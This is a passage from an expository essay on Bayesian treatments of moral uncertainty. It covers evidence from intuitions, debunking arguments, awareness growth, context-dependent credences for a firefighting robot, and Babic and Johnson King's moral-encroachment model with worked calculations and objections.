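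Beckstead makes an exception for counterexamples that expose something the theory's supporters never considered. According to average utilitarianism, the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. If everyone alive is suffering terribly, adding many people who suffer slightly less raises the average, so it counts as an improvement. People who liked the theory had mostly been thinking about populations that were well off, and hardly anyone doubts that adding miserable lives is bad. Beckstead thinks this case alone is enough to reject the theory.

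How much error to expect is partly an empirical question. Beckstead argues that people in the past were confidently wrong about the treatment of women, slaves and many other groups, and infers that people today are probably making similar mistakes. Sevilla (2019), in *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, reports the objection that those mistakes came from ignorance of facts that are now well known. Beckstead replies that emotion produces many moral judgements and people find reasons for them afterwards, so better information may not correct them. Bedke describes experiments in which the wording of a case changed the average response. People slightly disagreed with throwing a switch that "will result in the death" of one person, but slightly agreed when the same act was described as saving five. The order of the cases changed only how strongly people approved, and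 in some sets of cases it had no effect. Findings like these are a reason to bring the two likelihoods closer together, though not to make them equal.

Beckstead also infers that people should give more weight to simplicity. Someone torn between rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best results, and a theory with many separate duties might move towards rule consequentialism because it has fewer adjustable parts. Distrust of intuition supports this move only if combined with a prior that favours simple moral theories, and Beckstead acknowledges that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical of simplicity as a standard in ethics.

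### Other kinds of moral evidence

Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, considers other possible evidence, including testimony and guilt. If a wise friend says that disclosure would be wrong, and the adviser thinks the friend is more likely to say this if it is true, the adviser's credence in D should rise. Adopting the friend's credence outright, as one might adopt a meteorologist's, is harder to justify because the friend has little or no track record to check. Guilt may also be evidence for people who think it tends to follow wrongdoing, but only if it comes as some surprise, since someone who knew she would feel guilty learns nothing when she does.

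Moral theories may also have track records. Jeremy Bentham used his utilitarianism to argue for women's equality and for decriminalising homosexual acts, and many people now think he was right. Immanuel Kant opposed homosexuality and held that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects. Vallinder offers the comparison only as an illustration, since the difference may reflect the two men's temperaments rather than their theories, and present opinion is an imperfect guide to truth. The comparison also risks circularity, because people today may agree with Bentham partly through his influence.

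None of this evidence has a measured error rate. The philosopher Robert Cummins holds that people should calibrate their intuitions against an independent standard before relying on them. Bedke replies that nobody can calibrate perception this way either, so the demand leads to scepticism about everything. This is a good defence of giving intuitions some weight, but a Bayesian also has to decide how much, and the adviser's choice can depend on whether a likelihood is 0.8 or 0.6.

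### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument gives the origins of a moral belief as a reason to be less confident in it. For example, evolution might have made parents feel a special duty to their children whether or not that duty exists. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo works out how much such an argument should lower confidence in a belief.

He starts with a moral claim h that has a credence of 0.5. A person has the intuition that h, and she thinks she would have it with probability 0.9 if h is true and 0.1 if h is false, so her credence rises to 0.9. She then learns the debunking story S about where the intuition, I, came from. She should redo the update with likelihoods that take S into account:

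P(h | I, S) = P(I | S, h) × P(h) / [P(I | S, h) × P(h) + P(I | S, not-h) × P(not-h)]

Some debunking stories are about contingency. Had she grown up in another culture, she might easily have lacked the intuition, although the moral facts would have been the same. If this lowers the probability of the intuition given h from 0.9 to 0.5, her credence should be 0.83. Other stories are about inevitability. She would have had the intuition even if h were false. If this raises the probability of the intuition given not-h from 0.1 to 0.5, her credence should be 0.64. Yeo concludes that inevitability lowers her credence more than contingency does when the two change these probabilities by the same amount. This holds as long as the intuition still favours h after the change.

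The difference can affect a decision. Suppose the adviser has had two independent intuitions in favour of W, has a credence of 0.96 in W, and is about to disclose the secret. If a contingency story lowers the 0.8 to 0.5 for both intuitions, the credence falls to 0.90, and the adviser should still disclose. If an inevitability story raises the 0.2 to 0.5 for both, the credence falls to 0.79, and the adviser should ask the client instead.

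If a story about an intuition's origins makes the intuition equally likely whether or not a moral claim h is true, a person's credence in h returns to her prior. It falls below the prior only if the intuition becomes evidence against h. For example, with a prior of 0.5, her credence would fall to 0.27 if the intuition had a likelihood of 0.3 given h and 0.8 given not-h. Yeo knows of no real intuition like this, and imagines a demon who is an expert on morality and implants false intuitions. Debunkers who conclude that moral beliefs are probably false therefore need a further premise about the prior. The effect of the story also depends on how much weight the person gave the intuition before hearing it. Someone who had already allowed for the intuition's origins has nothing to correct, and someone who had dismissed it almost entirely might have to raise her credence.

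Yeo's calculation assumes that the story alone, without the intuition, is no evidence for or against h, just as learning that a medical test is unreliable is no evidence about whether a patient is ill. Some philosophers deny this. David Enoch argues that evolution tends to produce beliefs that promote survival, and that survival tends to be good, so moral beliefs with an evolutionary origin have some tendency to be true. Debunkers can object that he relies on the kind of moral belief they question. Even if they grant his point, its effect may be small. To restore a credence of 0.9 after the inevitability story, the story alone would have to raise the credence in h from 0.5 to about 0.83. Enoch allows that the correlation between survival and goodness could be quite weak.

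### Theories that nobody had considered

Bayes' rule redistributes credence among hypotheses that a person already has, but moral thinking often produces new ones. Vallinder illustrates this with a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that music lovers have connected your kidneys to an unconscious violinist, who will die if you disconnect him within nine months. Someone who has never heard of this case has no attitude at all, not even a vague credence, about whether you must stay connected.

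Vallinder thinks the same is true of much of what happens in reflective equilibrium, the method that John Rawls made standard in moral philosophy. A person using it revises her judgements about cases and her general principles until the principles account for the judgements. In Vallinder's example, someone judges that it was wrong to order steak yesterday and that she would have to save a child from drowning in a pond. She asks what these judgements have in common and arrives at the principle that an option is permissible if and only if it maximises total happiness. She had not assigned this principle any credence before, because she had not thought of it. A Bayesian account of the method therefore has to allow for awareness growth, in which a person adds new possibilities to those she already considers.

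Sometimes a new possibility divides an old one. The adviser might notice that welfare could consist either in pleasure or in getting what one wants, and split the 0.6 between two versions of W. Other new possibilities fall outside the existing theories. Suppose the adviser thinks of a role theory, on which professionals must keep to the role their clients hired them for, so that disclosure is wrong. If the adviser gives this theory a credence of 0.2, taken from W and D in proportion to their current credences, W falls to 0.48 and D to 0.32.

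Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule for such changes, called reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between credences in old propositions should stay the same. The adviser has kept the ratio of W to D at 3 to 2. But the credence that disclosure is the best option has fallen from 0.6 to 0.48, and the credence that it is not has risen from 0.4 to 0.52. The adviser could entertain both of these propositions before, so the change in their ratio violates the rule, although the adviser has done nothing unreasonable. Richard Bradley's weaker rule avoids this problem by requiring only that credences stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. On that assumption, the credence that disclosure is best is still 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

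Neither rule determines that the new theory should get 0.2. The adviser could have reserved some credence in advance for "none of the above", but critics object that this means assigning a number to a proposition one does not understand. The adviser also could not have used that credence to calculate expected choiceworthiness, since a theory nobody has thought of assigns no known scores. Vallinder concludes that rationality places looser constraints on people seeking reflective equilibrium than on people only updating on evidence. If so, the Bayesian account offers less guidance during the largest changes in someone's moral outlook.

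### Three objections

One objection is based on the necessity of moral truths. Even if people can have credences in necessary truths, as in the bet on a digit of π, it is unclear what "the probability of the intuition if D is true" could mean if D could not have been true. Vallinder discusses the same problem in an argument for the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both W and D breaks those rules, because exactly one of them is true. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between her credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for the true theory and 0 for the false one. Her inaccuracy is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever theory is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would reduce it to 0.50, so she can improve her accuracy without knowing anything about ethics. But if only one theory is possible, a credence of 1 in that theory is the most accurate in every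 possible world, and the argument seems to imply that everyone should be certain of it.

Vallinder replies that the false theories are still epistemically possible, meaning roughly that they could be true as far as anyone can tell, and that this is enough for the argument. Beckstead defends likelihoods in a similar way. Suppose a student cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but has an imperfect way of testing particular functions. Each success should make her more confident in the generalisation, and how much more depends on how often her test fails. She can ask how likely her results would be if the generalisation were false, even though it is necessarily true. Necessity therefore does not rule out likelihoods, though the student, unlike the adviser, can check her test against proven cases.

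Another objection is that nothing fixes the priors. Yeo gets his 0.5 by giving equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. This method gives W and D 0.5 each, but it gives W two thirds if the adviser counts two versions of W separately. Yeo treats the prior as a starting point that both sides of a debate grant without argument, which is less helpful to a person deciding alone.

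Scientists can hope that enough evidence will make their priors unimportant. Suppose two advisers start with credences in W of 0.1 and 0.6. After three independent intuitions, each of which multiplies the odds by 4, both are above 0.875 and should disclose. But this depends on the intuitions being independent, and if Beckstead is right about moral error, they often are not. More intuitions might then never bring the advisers' credences together, and the objection is most serious in that case. It matters less when a decision is the same for a wide range of priors, as it is for anyone whose credence stays between 0.25 and 0.875, and more if people may also adjust their priors to reflect how morally bad it would be to be wrong.

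Non-cognitivists raise a more radical objection. They hold that a moral judgement is something like a desire or a feeling of approval. Desires are not true or false, so it makes no sense to assign credences to them. Vallinder accepts that his conclusions depend on cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs, and leaves open whether a non-cognitivist could reinterpret his arguments. But non-cognitivists still have to explain how a person can be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and only half convinced that eating meat is gravely wrong. Her confidence varies separately from how serious she thinks the wrong is, and the strength of a single desire cannot represent both.

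### Whether people's moral judgements obey the rules of probability

Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril (2024), in *Empirical evidence for moral Bayesianism*, compared people's moral judgements with their beliefs and desires. They focused on finite additivity, the axiom that if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. If it cannot both rain and snow, someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.1 in snow should have a credence of 0.4 in one or the other. Desires do not seem to work like this. Someone who would quite like tea and quite like coffee does not want "tea or coffee" twice as much.

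The researchers tested how closely degrees of moral judgement obey the axiom, compared with degrees of belief and desire. The results generally converged in showing that moral judgements were more like beliefs than desires in this respect. The researchers also report that moral Bayesianism, the view that rational confidence in moral judgements has the structure of probability, has predictive power.

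The finding is some evidence against a non-cognitivist who expects moral judgements to behave like desires. But it is only comparative, so moral judgements could be closer to beliefs than to desires and still violate additivity. It also cannot settle how confident people ought to be. If the judgements had violated additivity badly, a Bayesian could have said that the subjects were reasoning poorly, as psychologists say of overconfident people. Since a violation would not have refuted the Bayesian norm, conformity does not establish it.

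To support the norm, a Bayesian needs something like the argument from accuracy. Vallinder also considers Dutch book arguments, which derive the rules of probability from betting. A person with a credence of 0.6 in both W and D would regard 60p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if W is true, and for a bet that pays £1 if D is true. She would then pay £1.20 for a guaranteed return of £1. Nobody could settle such bets, but the argument can be read as exposing an inconsistency in how she values them. It assumes that she can rationally value the bets in a way that conflicts with her moral convictions. Vallinder is less convinced by arguments that derive credences from a person's preferences among options. To apply to moral doubt in general, these arguments have to assume that value is always comparable across moral theories.

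### Credences that differ between actions

In all of these accounts, a person has one credence in each theory at a time. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose giving an artificial agent a separate set of credences for each action. The agent acts on the moral views of a population, so its credence in a theory represents the share of people who favour it. Researchers typically collect these views using simplified scenarios, and a theory that people favour in them may be hard to apply reliably in a real emergency.

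Szabo and Modgil give the example of a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. To judge the left room by utilitarianism, it has to predict how long the blockade will last, but it has too little time and computing power to do this well. Szabo and Modgil represent this with a reliability factor of 0.1. The other factors are all 1, because the robot can easily apply its rule about people in danger and predict that it would save the patient.

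For each action, the robot multiplies its credence in each theory by the relevant factor and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For the left room, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the duty-based theory, which become about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Under a second, more cautious rule, the robot instead takes the smaller of the credence and the factor before rescaling, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

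Szabo and Modgil then suppose that the left room scores 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on the duty-based theory, while the right room scores 0 and 3. With the cautious rule, the expected scores are 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. It would have made the same choice without the adjustment, since the original credences give expected scores of 0.6 and 1.2.

In a second version of the example, the adjustment does change the choice. The two theories are now act utilitarianism, on which the robot always calculates consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, on which it follows established rules where it has them and calculates only where it does not. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the right room, so two-level utilitarianism has a factor of 1 there. Every other judgement requires calculation and has a factor of 0.1. The first adjustment rule gives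 these weights:

| Theory | Weight for left room | Score of left room | Weight for right room | Score of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |

The left room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore goes to the right room, although the left room is better on both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an option that is better than another on every theory to rank higher overall.

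Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen whenever option a is worse than option b on every theory, but a's score on some theory u is higher than b's score on another theory v. If the robot puts nearly all the weight for a on u and nearly all the weight for b on v, the expected scores are close enough to u(a) and v(b) that a wins. Under the multiplying rule, a context produces these weights if each factor is proportional to the desired weight divided by the original credence, with the factors scaled down until none is above 1. A similar construction works for the cautious rule. The proof shows that such contexts are mathematically possible, but not how often a real robot would meet one.

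Szabo and Modgil regard the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of its male applicants than of its female applicants, although each department admitted a larger share of its female applicants. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's calculation, the theories correspond to departments and the actions to the two groups of applicants, because the theories get different weights for each action, as the departments do for men and women.

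The comparison with Berkeley admissions does not justify overriding the theories when they all agree, even though the arithmetic is the same. The weights at Berkeley differed because men and women had applied to different departments. The robot compares two actions at one moment, with the same credences in the theories for both. Someone who wants to know whether the departments favoured men should trust the departmental figures over the total, which suggests that the robot should trust the theories when they agree.

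The result also depends on each theory's zero point. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores does not change the theory, but the left room then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4 and the right room scores 0.13 × 3 + 0.87 × 3 = 3, so the robot goes left. Under ordinary MEC, such a shift raises every option's score by the same amount and cannot affect the choice. Unless the zero points mean something, the robot's decision to go right depends on a convention about where to set zero.

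These weights are probably not credences. An agent cannot coherently believe act utilitarianism to degree 0.6 when it considers one room and 0.13 when it considers the other. The weights combine support for a theory with how reliably the robot applies it. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences in these ways, or that agents should.

Doubt about a prediction is better handled in the factual part of the calculation than in the credences in moral theories. Suppose that on both theories the left room scores 2 points less if the blockade is about to end, and let q be the probability that it will last. The expected score of the left room is then 2q − 1 on act utilitarianism and 2q + 2 on two-level utilitarianism, compared with 0 and 3 for the right room. On both theories, the left room is better if q is above 0.5 and the right room is better if q is below 0.5. A robot that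 doubts its forecast enough to put q below 0.5 will therefore save the patient, with its credences still at 0.6 and 0.4. A robot with no time to estimate q carefully could use a rough figure.

Szabo and Modgil also list some contextual factors that are not about prediction, such as novelty. They suggest lowering the credence in a rule-based theory when a case arises that the rule was not written for, such as an ambulance entering a park where vehicles are banned. An agent could instead divide its credence between a version of the theory with an exception for emergencies and a version without one. This would represent its doubt about the content of the rule, and the agent could use the same credences for every action.

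## A Bayesian model of two norms whose relative weight is unknown

In *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) ask what an agent should believe when she is sure that two norms apply but unsure how much each counts. In their main example, a student tells her professor that another student sexually assaulted her. The professor has recently learned that colleges in the state disciplined the accused in 70 of the 100 cases reported last year, and must decide how confident to be that the accused student is guilty.

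Under the Benefit of the Doubt Norm, the professor should be cautious, because punishing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go. Under the Victim Deference Norm, she should be ready to believe the student, because complaints of sexual assault often go unanswered. The professor accepts both norms but does not know whether one matters twice as much as the other or half as much.

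Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief or credence is justified, even when they have no bearing on its accuracy. Quanbeck and Worsnip's *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* describes a common version, on which a person needs stronger evidence for a belief when relying on it risks serious practical or moral harm. If only believing carries such risks, she can suspend judgement until she knows more. The professor can't do this safely, because suspending judgement would mean failing to believe her student. Other encroachment theorists hold that a belief can itself wrong someone. They can't easily advise her either, since she might wrong the accused by believing the accusation and the student by not believing it. Babic and Johnson King therefore work with credences, which can reflect finer trade-offs.

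### From the cost of errors to a prior

The model builds on an earlier paper, *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (Babic and Johnson King 2019). It starts from scoring rules, which penalise credences for inaccuracy. Under the best-known rule, the Brier score, a credence of p in a claim receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. The Brier score treats high credence in a falsehood (a false positive error) and low credence in a truth (a false negative error) symmetrically.

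Someone who thinks one error is worse than the other can use an asymmetric rule, as long as it is strictly proper, meaning that a person who judges by the rule always expects her own credence to score better than any other. Doubling the Brier penalty for false positives violates this requirement, because someone with a credence of 0.5 would then expect a credence of 1/3 to score better. But infinitely many asymmetric rules satisfy it, and Babic and Johnson King let the agent's moral views determine which one she uses. They look for the least risky credence under that rule, which is the one that has the same penalty whether the claim is true or false. This credence is 0.5 for the Brier score and lower for someone who worries more about false positives.

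The least risky credence becomes the mean of the agent's prior for θ, the proportion of accused students who are guilty. The prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

and whose mean is α / (α + β). The two parameters work like a count of imaginary earlier cases, α guilty and β innocent. Their ratio fixes the mean, and their sum fixes how slowly the mean moves when real cases arrive. After n real cases, t of them guilty, the estimate for the next case is

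(α + t) / (α + β + n)

Suppose the professor thinks that disciplining an innocent student is much worse than failing to believe a victim and letting a guilty student go unpunished. Babic and Johnson King represent this with α = 10 and β = 20, so her prior mean is 1/3. If she assumes for now that colleges disciplined all and only the guilty, her estimate becomes (10 + 70) / (30 + 100) = 80/130, or about 0.615, which they report as 0.61. This estimate uses only the records. The student's own account is further evidence, and its strength depends on details the example doesn't specify.

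A person with a uniform prior, α = β = 1, would arrive at 71/102, or about 0.70. Babic and Johnson King argued in their earlier paper that even a uniform prior reflects a value judgement, namely that the two errors are exactly equally bad, so this answer is not neutral. The professor also cannot avoid having a prior by always matching her credence to the observed frequency. She would need α and β to be zero, and the area under the resulting curve is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution.

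The earlier paper applied the method to a case in which erring in one direction is morally worse. A survey finds that 150 of 500 women working at universities are faculty members and the rest are administrative assistants. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and updates on the survey by Bayes' rule will have a credence of about 0.30 that Mary, who is about to start work at a university, will be on the faculty. Someone who thinks it worse to underestimate Mary might start as if they had already met 300 women on the faculty and 100 assistants, and the same update would then give them a credence of 450/900 = 0.5.

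### Making the weights uncertain

In the earlier paper, the agent knows exactly how bad each error is, but the professor does not. Babic and Johnson King therefore treat α and β as unknown and give each its own prior. They use normal distributions with a mean of 10 for α, a mean of 20 for β and a standard deviation of 3 for both, cut off at zero because a norm cannot have negative importance. The professor is about 95 per cent confident that α lies between 4 and 16 and that β lies between 14 and 26. The ranges overlap, so she gives some credence to the possibility that the Victim Deference Norm matters more.

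She updates all three unknowns together:

p(θ, α, β | records) ∝ p(records | θ) × p(θ | α, β) × p(α) × p(β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". This model has no simple formula for the answer, so Babic and Johnson King approximate it by random sampling on a computer. They report these estimates of the probability that the accused student is guilty:

| The professor's attitude | Estimate |
|---|---|
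| Certain that α = 10 and β = 20 | 0.61 |
| Modest moral uncertainty (standard deviations of 3) | 0.64 |
| Large moral uncertainty (standard deviations of 10) | 0.68 |
| Modest moral uncertainty, and some records are wrong | 0.55 |

They explain that, in the first three figures, a less definite prior influences the estimate less, so the estimate moves towards the 0.70 in the records.

Our own calculation shows that updating everything together also revises α and β. A rate of 70 in 100 is surprising if the prior mean is 1/3, so the update shifts credence towards values that make it less surprising. In the modest case, the most probable values move from 10 and 20 to about 13.4 and 16.2, and the formula then gives 83.4/129.6, or 0.64. This revision accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.61 and 0.64. If the professor instead averaged the formula over her original credences about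 α and β, she would get about 0.62 in both the modest and the large case.

But α and β are supposed to represent how much the norms matter, and it is hard to see why disciplinary records should be evidence of that. Suppose the professor gives equal probability to two views, one with α = 10 and β = 20, and the other with these values reversed. After she learns that colleges disciplined 70 of the 100 accused, her odds on the second view rise to about 600 to 1, so she becomes almost certain that disbelieving victims is the worse error.

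Babic and Johnson King allow that the reasons for a particular prior over α and β may be partly factual. If the parameters partly express a guess about how many accused students are guilty, the professor should revise them in light of the records. But then 0.64 and 0.68 do not measure the effect of moral uncertainty alone. Another approach is to average the candidate scoring rules, weighted by her credence in each. An average of strictly proper rules is also strictly proper, and it has a single least risky credence, which would fix a single prior mean. Moral uncertainty would then affect her prior, and the records would change only her view of θ. This is closer to the averaging in MEC.

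The figure of 0.55 allows for errors in the records, since some disciplined students may be innocent and some guilty students may escape discipline. Babic and Johnson King set these two error rates at about 0.1 and 0.3 and conclude that distrust of the records moves the estimate back towards the prior. They infer that arguing people out of some of their moral doubt, or giving them reasons to doubt the data, can make them slower to draw morally troubling conclusions from statistics.

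In the code in the paper's appendix, 0.55 is the expected rate at which colleges discipline accused students, if they discipline 70 per cent of the guilty and 10 per cent of the innocent. It is therefore doubtful that 0.55 is the probability of guilt. The proportion who are guilty, θ, must then satisfy 0.7θ + 0.1(1 − θ) = 0.55, which gives θ = 0.75. On these assumptions, allowing for errors should raise the professor's estimate of guilt above her earlier 0.64, because the usual error is to let a guilty student go. Unreliable records deserve less weight, but distrusting them can raise or lower the estimate, depending on which errors are common.

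### The uncertain agent and the indifferent one

When the professor's moral uncertainty is large, the resulting estimate of 0.68 is close to that of someone who thinks the two errors are exactly equally bad. In their earlier paper, Babic and Johnson King called such a person "a jerk" if the error is a demeaning assumption about someone because of their race or gender. They call a person "morally spineless" if he or she will not rule out any view of the norms' relative importance, even that one matters a billion times more than the other. They conclude that maximal moral uncertainty looks like committed indifference in practice. Diffuse priors about facts usually show open-mindedness, but Babic and Johnson King think that such priors can be a vice in ethics, and that the professor should at least dismiss the outlandish ratios.

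They consider moderate moral uncertainty reasonable and complete confidence in one precise moral theory dogmatic, so they do not conclude that she should be certain. They acknowledge that their result resembles Weatherson's call for moral bravery, but do not share the view that moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what one should do. They describe their argument as a prima facie case against spinelessness, which an opponent could answer by rejecting moral encroachment or by finding another difference between the two characters.

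### From credence to action

One such difference appears when the two characters have to act. Babic and Johnson King model only belief, and the derivation that follows is not theirs. Suppose the professor sits on a panel that must decide, once, whether to discipline the accused student. Let p be her credence that he is guilty, F the moral cost of disciplining him if he is innocent, and M the moral cost of not disciplining him if he is guilty. She is unsure how large F and M are, but her uncertainty about them is independent of whether he is guilty. Then:

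Expected cost of disciplining = (1 − p) × E[F]

Expected cost of not disciplining = p × E[M]

where E[F] and E[M] are the means of the two costs. She should discipline him if

p > E[F] / (E[F] + E[M])

Only the mean costs affect the result, so the spread of her credences around them makes no difference. The same is true in the confidentiality case. If the adviser thinks a breach is equally likely to score −10 or −50 on the duty theory, the mean is still −30 and the expected choiceworthiness of disclosure is still −6.

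If wrongly disciplining an innocent student is on average twice as bad as wrongly sparing a guilty one, the professor should discipline the student only if her credence that the student is guilty exceeds 2/3, or about 0.667. She should therefore discipline the student at 0.68 but not at 0.64. Her records and her view of how bad the two errors are on average are the same in both cases, but at 0.68 she is less sure how bad each error is. This greater uncertainty changes the decision by raising her credence, while the threshold stays the same. The numbers only illustrate the model, and a real panel would need evidence about the particular student.

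This also separates the uncertain person from the indifferent one. Suppose colleges had disciplined 60 of the 100 accused, so that both people had nearly the same credence, a little below 0.6. The indifferent person, whose threshold is 0.5, would discipline the student. The uncertain person would not, provided she still thinks that false blame is on average twice as bad as the opposite error.

The derivation assumes that the professor makes a single decision. If she could study the moral question first, the spread would matter, because it affects the value of learning the answer. The derivation also assumes that F and M are independent of whether the student is guilty. If they aren't, she should use the mean of F given that he is innocent and the mean of M given that he is guilty.

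The means also need a common unit. Suppose she thinks false blame is equally likely to be four times as bad as a missed offence or a quarter as bad. If she sets the badness of a missed offence at 1, the mean badness of false blame is 2.125 and the threshold is 0.68. If she sets the badness of false blame at 1, the threshold is 0.32. Her credences about the ratio are the same in both calculations, so they do not determine what she should do unless she also chooses which badness to hold fixed.

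### Whether the same cost counts twice

A professor who follows both the model and the decision rule uses the cost of false blame in two places. It lowers her credence that the student is guilty, and it raises the credence she needs before disciplining him. To see the effect, take the version without moral uncertainty and compare it with a uniform prior and a threshold of 0.5, which treat the errors as equally bad:

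| Where the greater cost of false blame enters | Credence | Threshold | Discipline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The act only | 0.70 | 0.667 | Yes |
| The belief only | 0.615 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Both | 0.615 | 0.667 | No |

She disciplines the student if the cost affects only her act or only her belief, but not if it affects both. With a uniform prior, she would discipline the student only if colleges had disciplined at least 68 of the 100 accused. If the cost affects both her act and her belief, she would need at least 77. She therefore acts like someone with a uniform prior who thinks false blame is about 3.2 times as bad, although she thinks it is only twice as bad. The distortion is larger when there is less evidence. With only ten records, her credence would be 20/40 = 0.5 even if colleges had disciplined the accused in all ten, which is still below the threshold.

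The adviser could make the same mistake. The threshold of 0.875 for disclosure is high because a breach would be very bad if the duty theory is true. If the adviser's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in the welfare theory, disclosure is the better option. If the adviser lowered that credence to 0.85 because a mistaken disclosure would be terrible, the −30 would be counted twice, once in the threshold and again in the credence.

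Babic and Johnson King could reply that the objection depends on there being an original credence, 0.70, which moral considerations then distort. They think no such credence exists, because every prior reflects some judgement about the errors. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the uniform prior as correct. But whatever prior she would otherwise have had, if she shifts it because of a harm and then weighs the same harm in her decision, she counts the harm twice and will be more cautious than her own estimate of it supports.

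A better defence is that the belief and the act may involve different harms. If it wrongs a person to think him guilty of assault, even if the thought has no consequences, that wrong can affect the credence while the harm of punishment affects the act. The professor would then count each harm once. But when Babic and Johnson King interpret the values 10 and 20, they mention the harms of disciplining an innocent person and of letting a guilty one go unpunished, which are mostly harms of acting or failing to act. Their comparison with a weather forecaster raises the same issue. A forecaster may lean towards predicting a tornado because missing one would be a disaster. If the public takes the forecast as a plain probability and adds its own margin of safety, the disaster counts twice.

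### Objections to moral encroachment on credences

Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, argue that moral stakes should affect decisions about how to act but not credences. In one of their examples, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at his Washington club when a woman assumed from his race that he worked there and demanded that he fetch her coat. Many encroachment theorists hold that her belief wronged him. Goodsell and Hawthorne think the main wrong was the demand. They imagine a union organiser visiting a similar club who makes the same assumption about a man of her own ethnic group and introduces herself because she wants the staff to unionise. Her assumption rests on the same kind of statistics, but it is far from clear that she wrongs him.

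In their formal objections, Victor is visiting a company and hears a woman called Joan talking in the corridor. He knows that exactly 10 of the company's 1,000 women are managers. The rules of probability require his credences that each woman is a manager to average 1 per cent. If he raises his credence for Joan out of respect for her, he has to lower it for someone else, so he favours Joan without being more generous to women overall. Giving up the rules of probability would not help him much. Suppose he can bet that each of the 1,000 women is a manager, at a price slightly too high for a 1 per cent chance. If he takes every bet, he is certain to lose money overall, so he has to treat at least some of the women as very unlikely to be managers.

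Babic and Johnson King had set aside such cases in their earlier paper, arguing that people rarely lack information that distinguishes members of a group. Goodsell and Hawthorne answer that this is irrelevant, because the individual credences must average 1 per cent whether or not they are equal. That seems right, but the professor's situation is different because she has to predict a new case from a record of earlier ones.

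Goodsell and Hawthorne's second version of the example is closer to hers. Victor no longer knows how many women are managers. He picks 300 of the 1,000 names, apparently at random, and learns that none is a manager. If there were 100 women managers, the probability of such a sample would be about 10⁻¹⁷. If he still expects many, he must either have been overwhelmingly confident of this at the start or suspect that something biased his choice of names. Goodsell and Hawthorne compare the second option to believing a conspiracy theory. They also find it morally objectionable, because Victor would treat the 300 women as unrepresentative without evidence and be slow to notice that the company is sexist.

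In the Beta model with α = 10 and β = 20, Victor's credence that the next woman he asks about is a manager would be 10/330, or about 3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a uniform prior. He can reach this credence without suspecting his sample. But before taking the sample, he would have given a probability of less than one in a trillion to the possibility that 1 per cent or fewer of the women were managers. A much weaker prior with the same mean, α = 1 and β = 2, avoids that extreme confidence, but it gives him a credence of 1/303, practically the same as the uniform prior.

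The professor faces a similar choice. If she sets α = 10 and β = 20, then before seeing any records she puts the probability that 70 per cent or more of accused students are guilty at about 1 in 58,000. Her view that false blame is worse than a missed offence doesn't justify being so sure that the share is below 70 per cent. With α = 1 and β = 2, she would end up with a credence of 0.69, almost the same as someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad.

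Part of Babic and Johnson King's defence of their approach applies here. They do not claim that every prior is permissible, and they hold that for each permissible prior, enough evidence would make the unwelcome conclusion more likely than not. How bad each error would be determines only the mean of the prior, and the agent chooses the prior's strength partly by considering how good her evidence is likely to be. This lets them reject the priors most resistant to evidence. But a prior weak enough to reflect modesty about the facts has little effect once there are a hundred records, so the model protects the accused, or Joan, mainly when evidence is scarce.

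Goodsell and Hawthorne also imagine aliens who watch Victor take his sample and know nothing about human society. The aliens form a low estimate of the number of women managers. Then they learn that management jobs are desirable and that sexism keeps women out of them. If moral encroachment is correct, their estimate should now rise, because the question is morally sensitive. Yet evidence of barriers to promotion is a reason to expect fewer women managers. Babic and Johnson King accept a related point in their earlier paper, where they say that someone who never expects members of disadvantaged groups to have socially disvalued traits may overlook the effects of injustice, so morality probably requires less than complete reluctance to expect such traits. This makes the rise in the aliens' estimate smaller, but it does not explain why learning about sexism should raise the estimate.

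## Inferring norms from behaviour and weighing them against reward

The professor knew that both norms applied and was unsure only how much each counted. A newcomer to a community often does not know which norms apply, and they may not be written down, but she can watch what people do. In a Bayesian treatment, each candidate norm is a hypothesis and other people's actions are the evidence, just as intuitions are evidence for moral theories.

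### Norms as shared constraints

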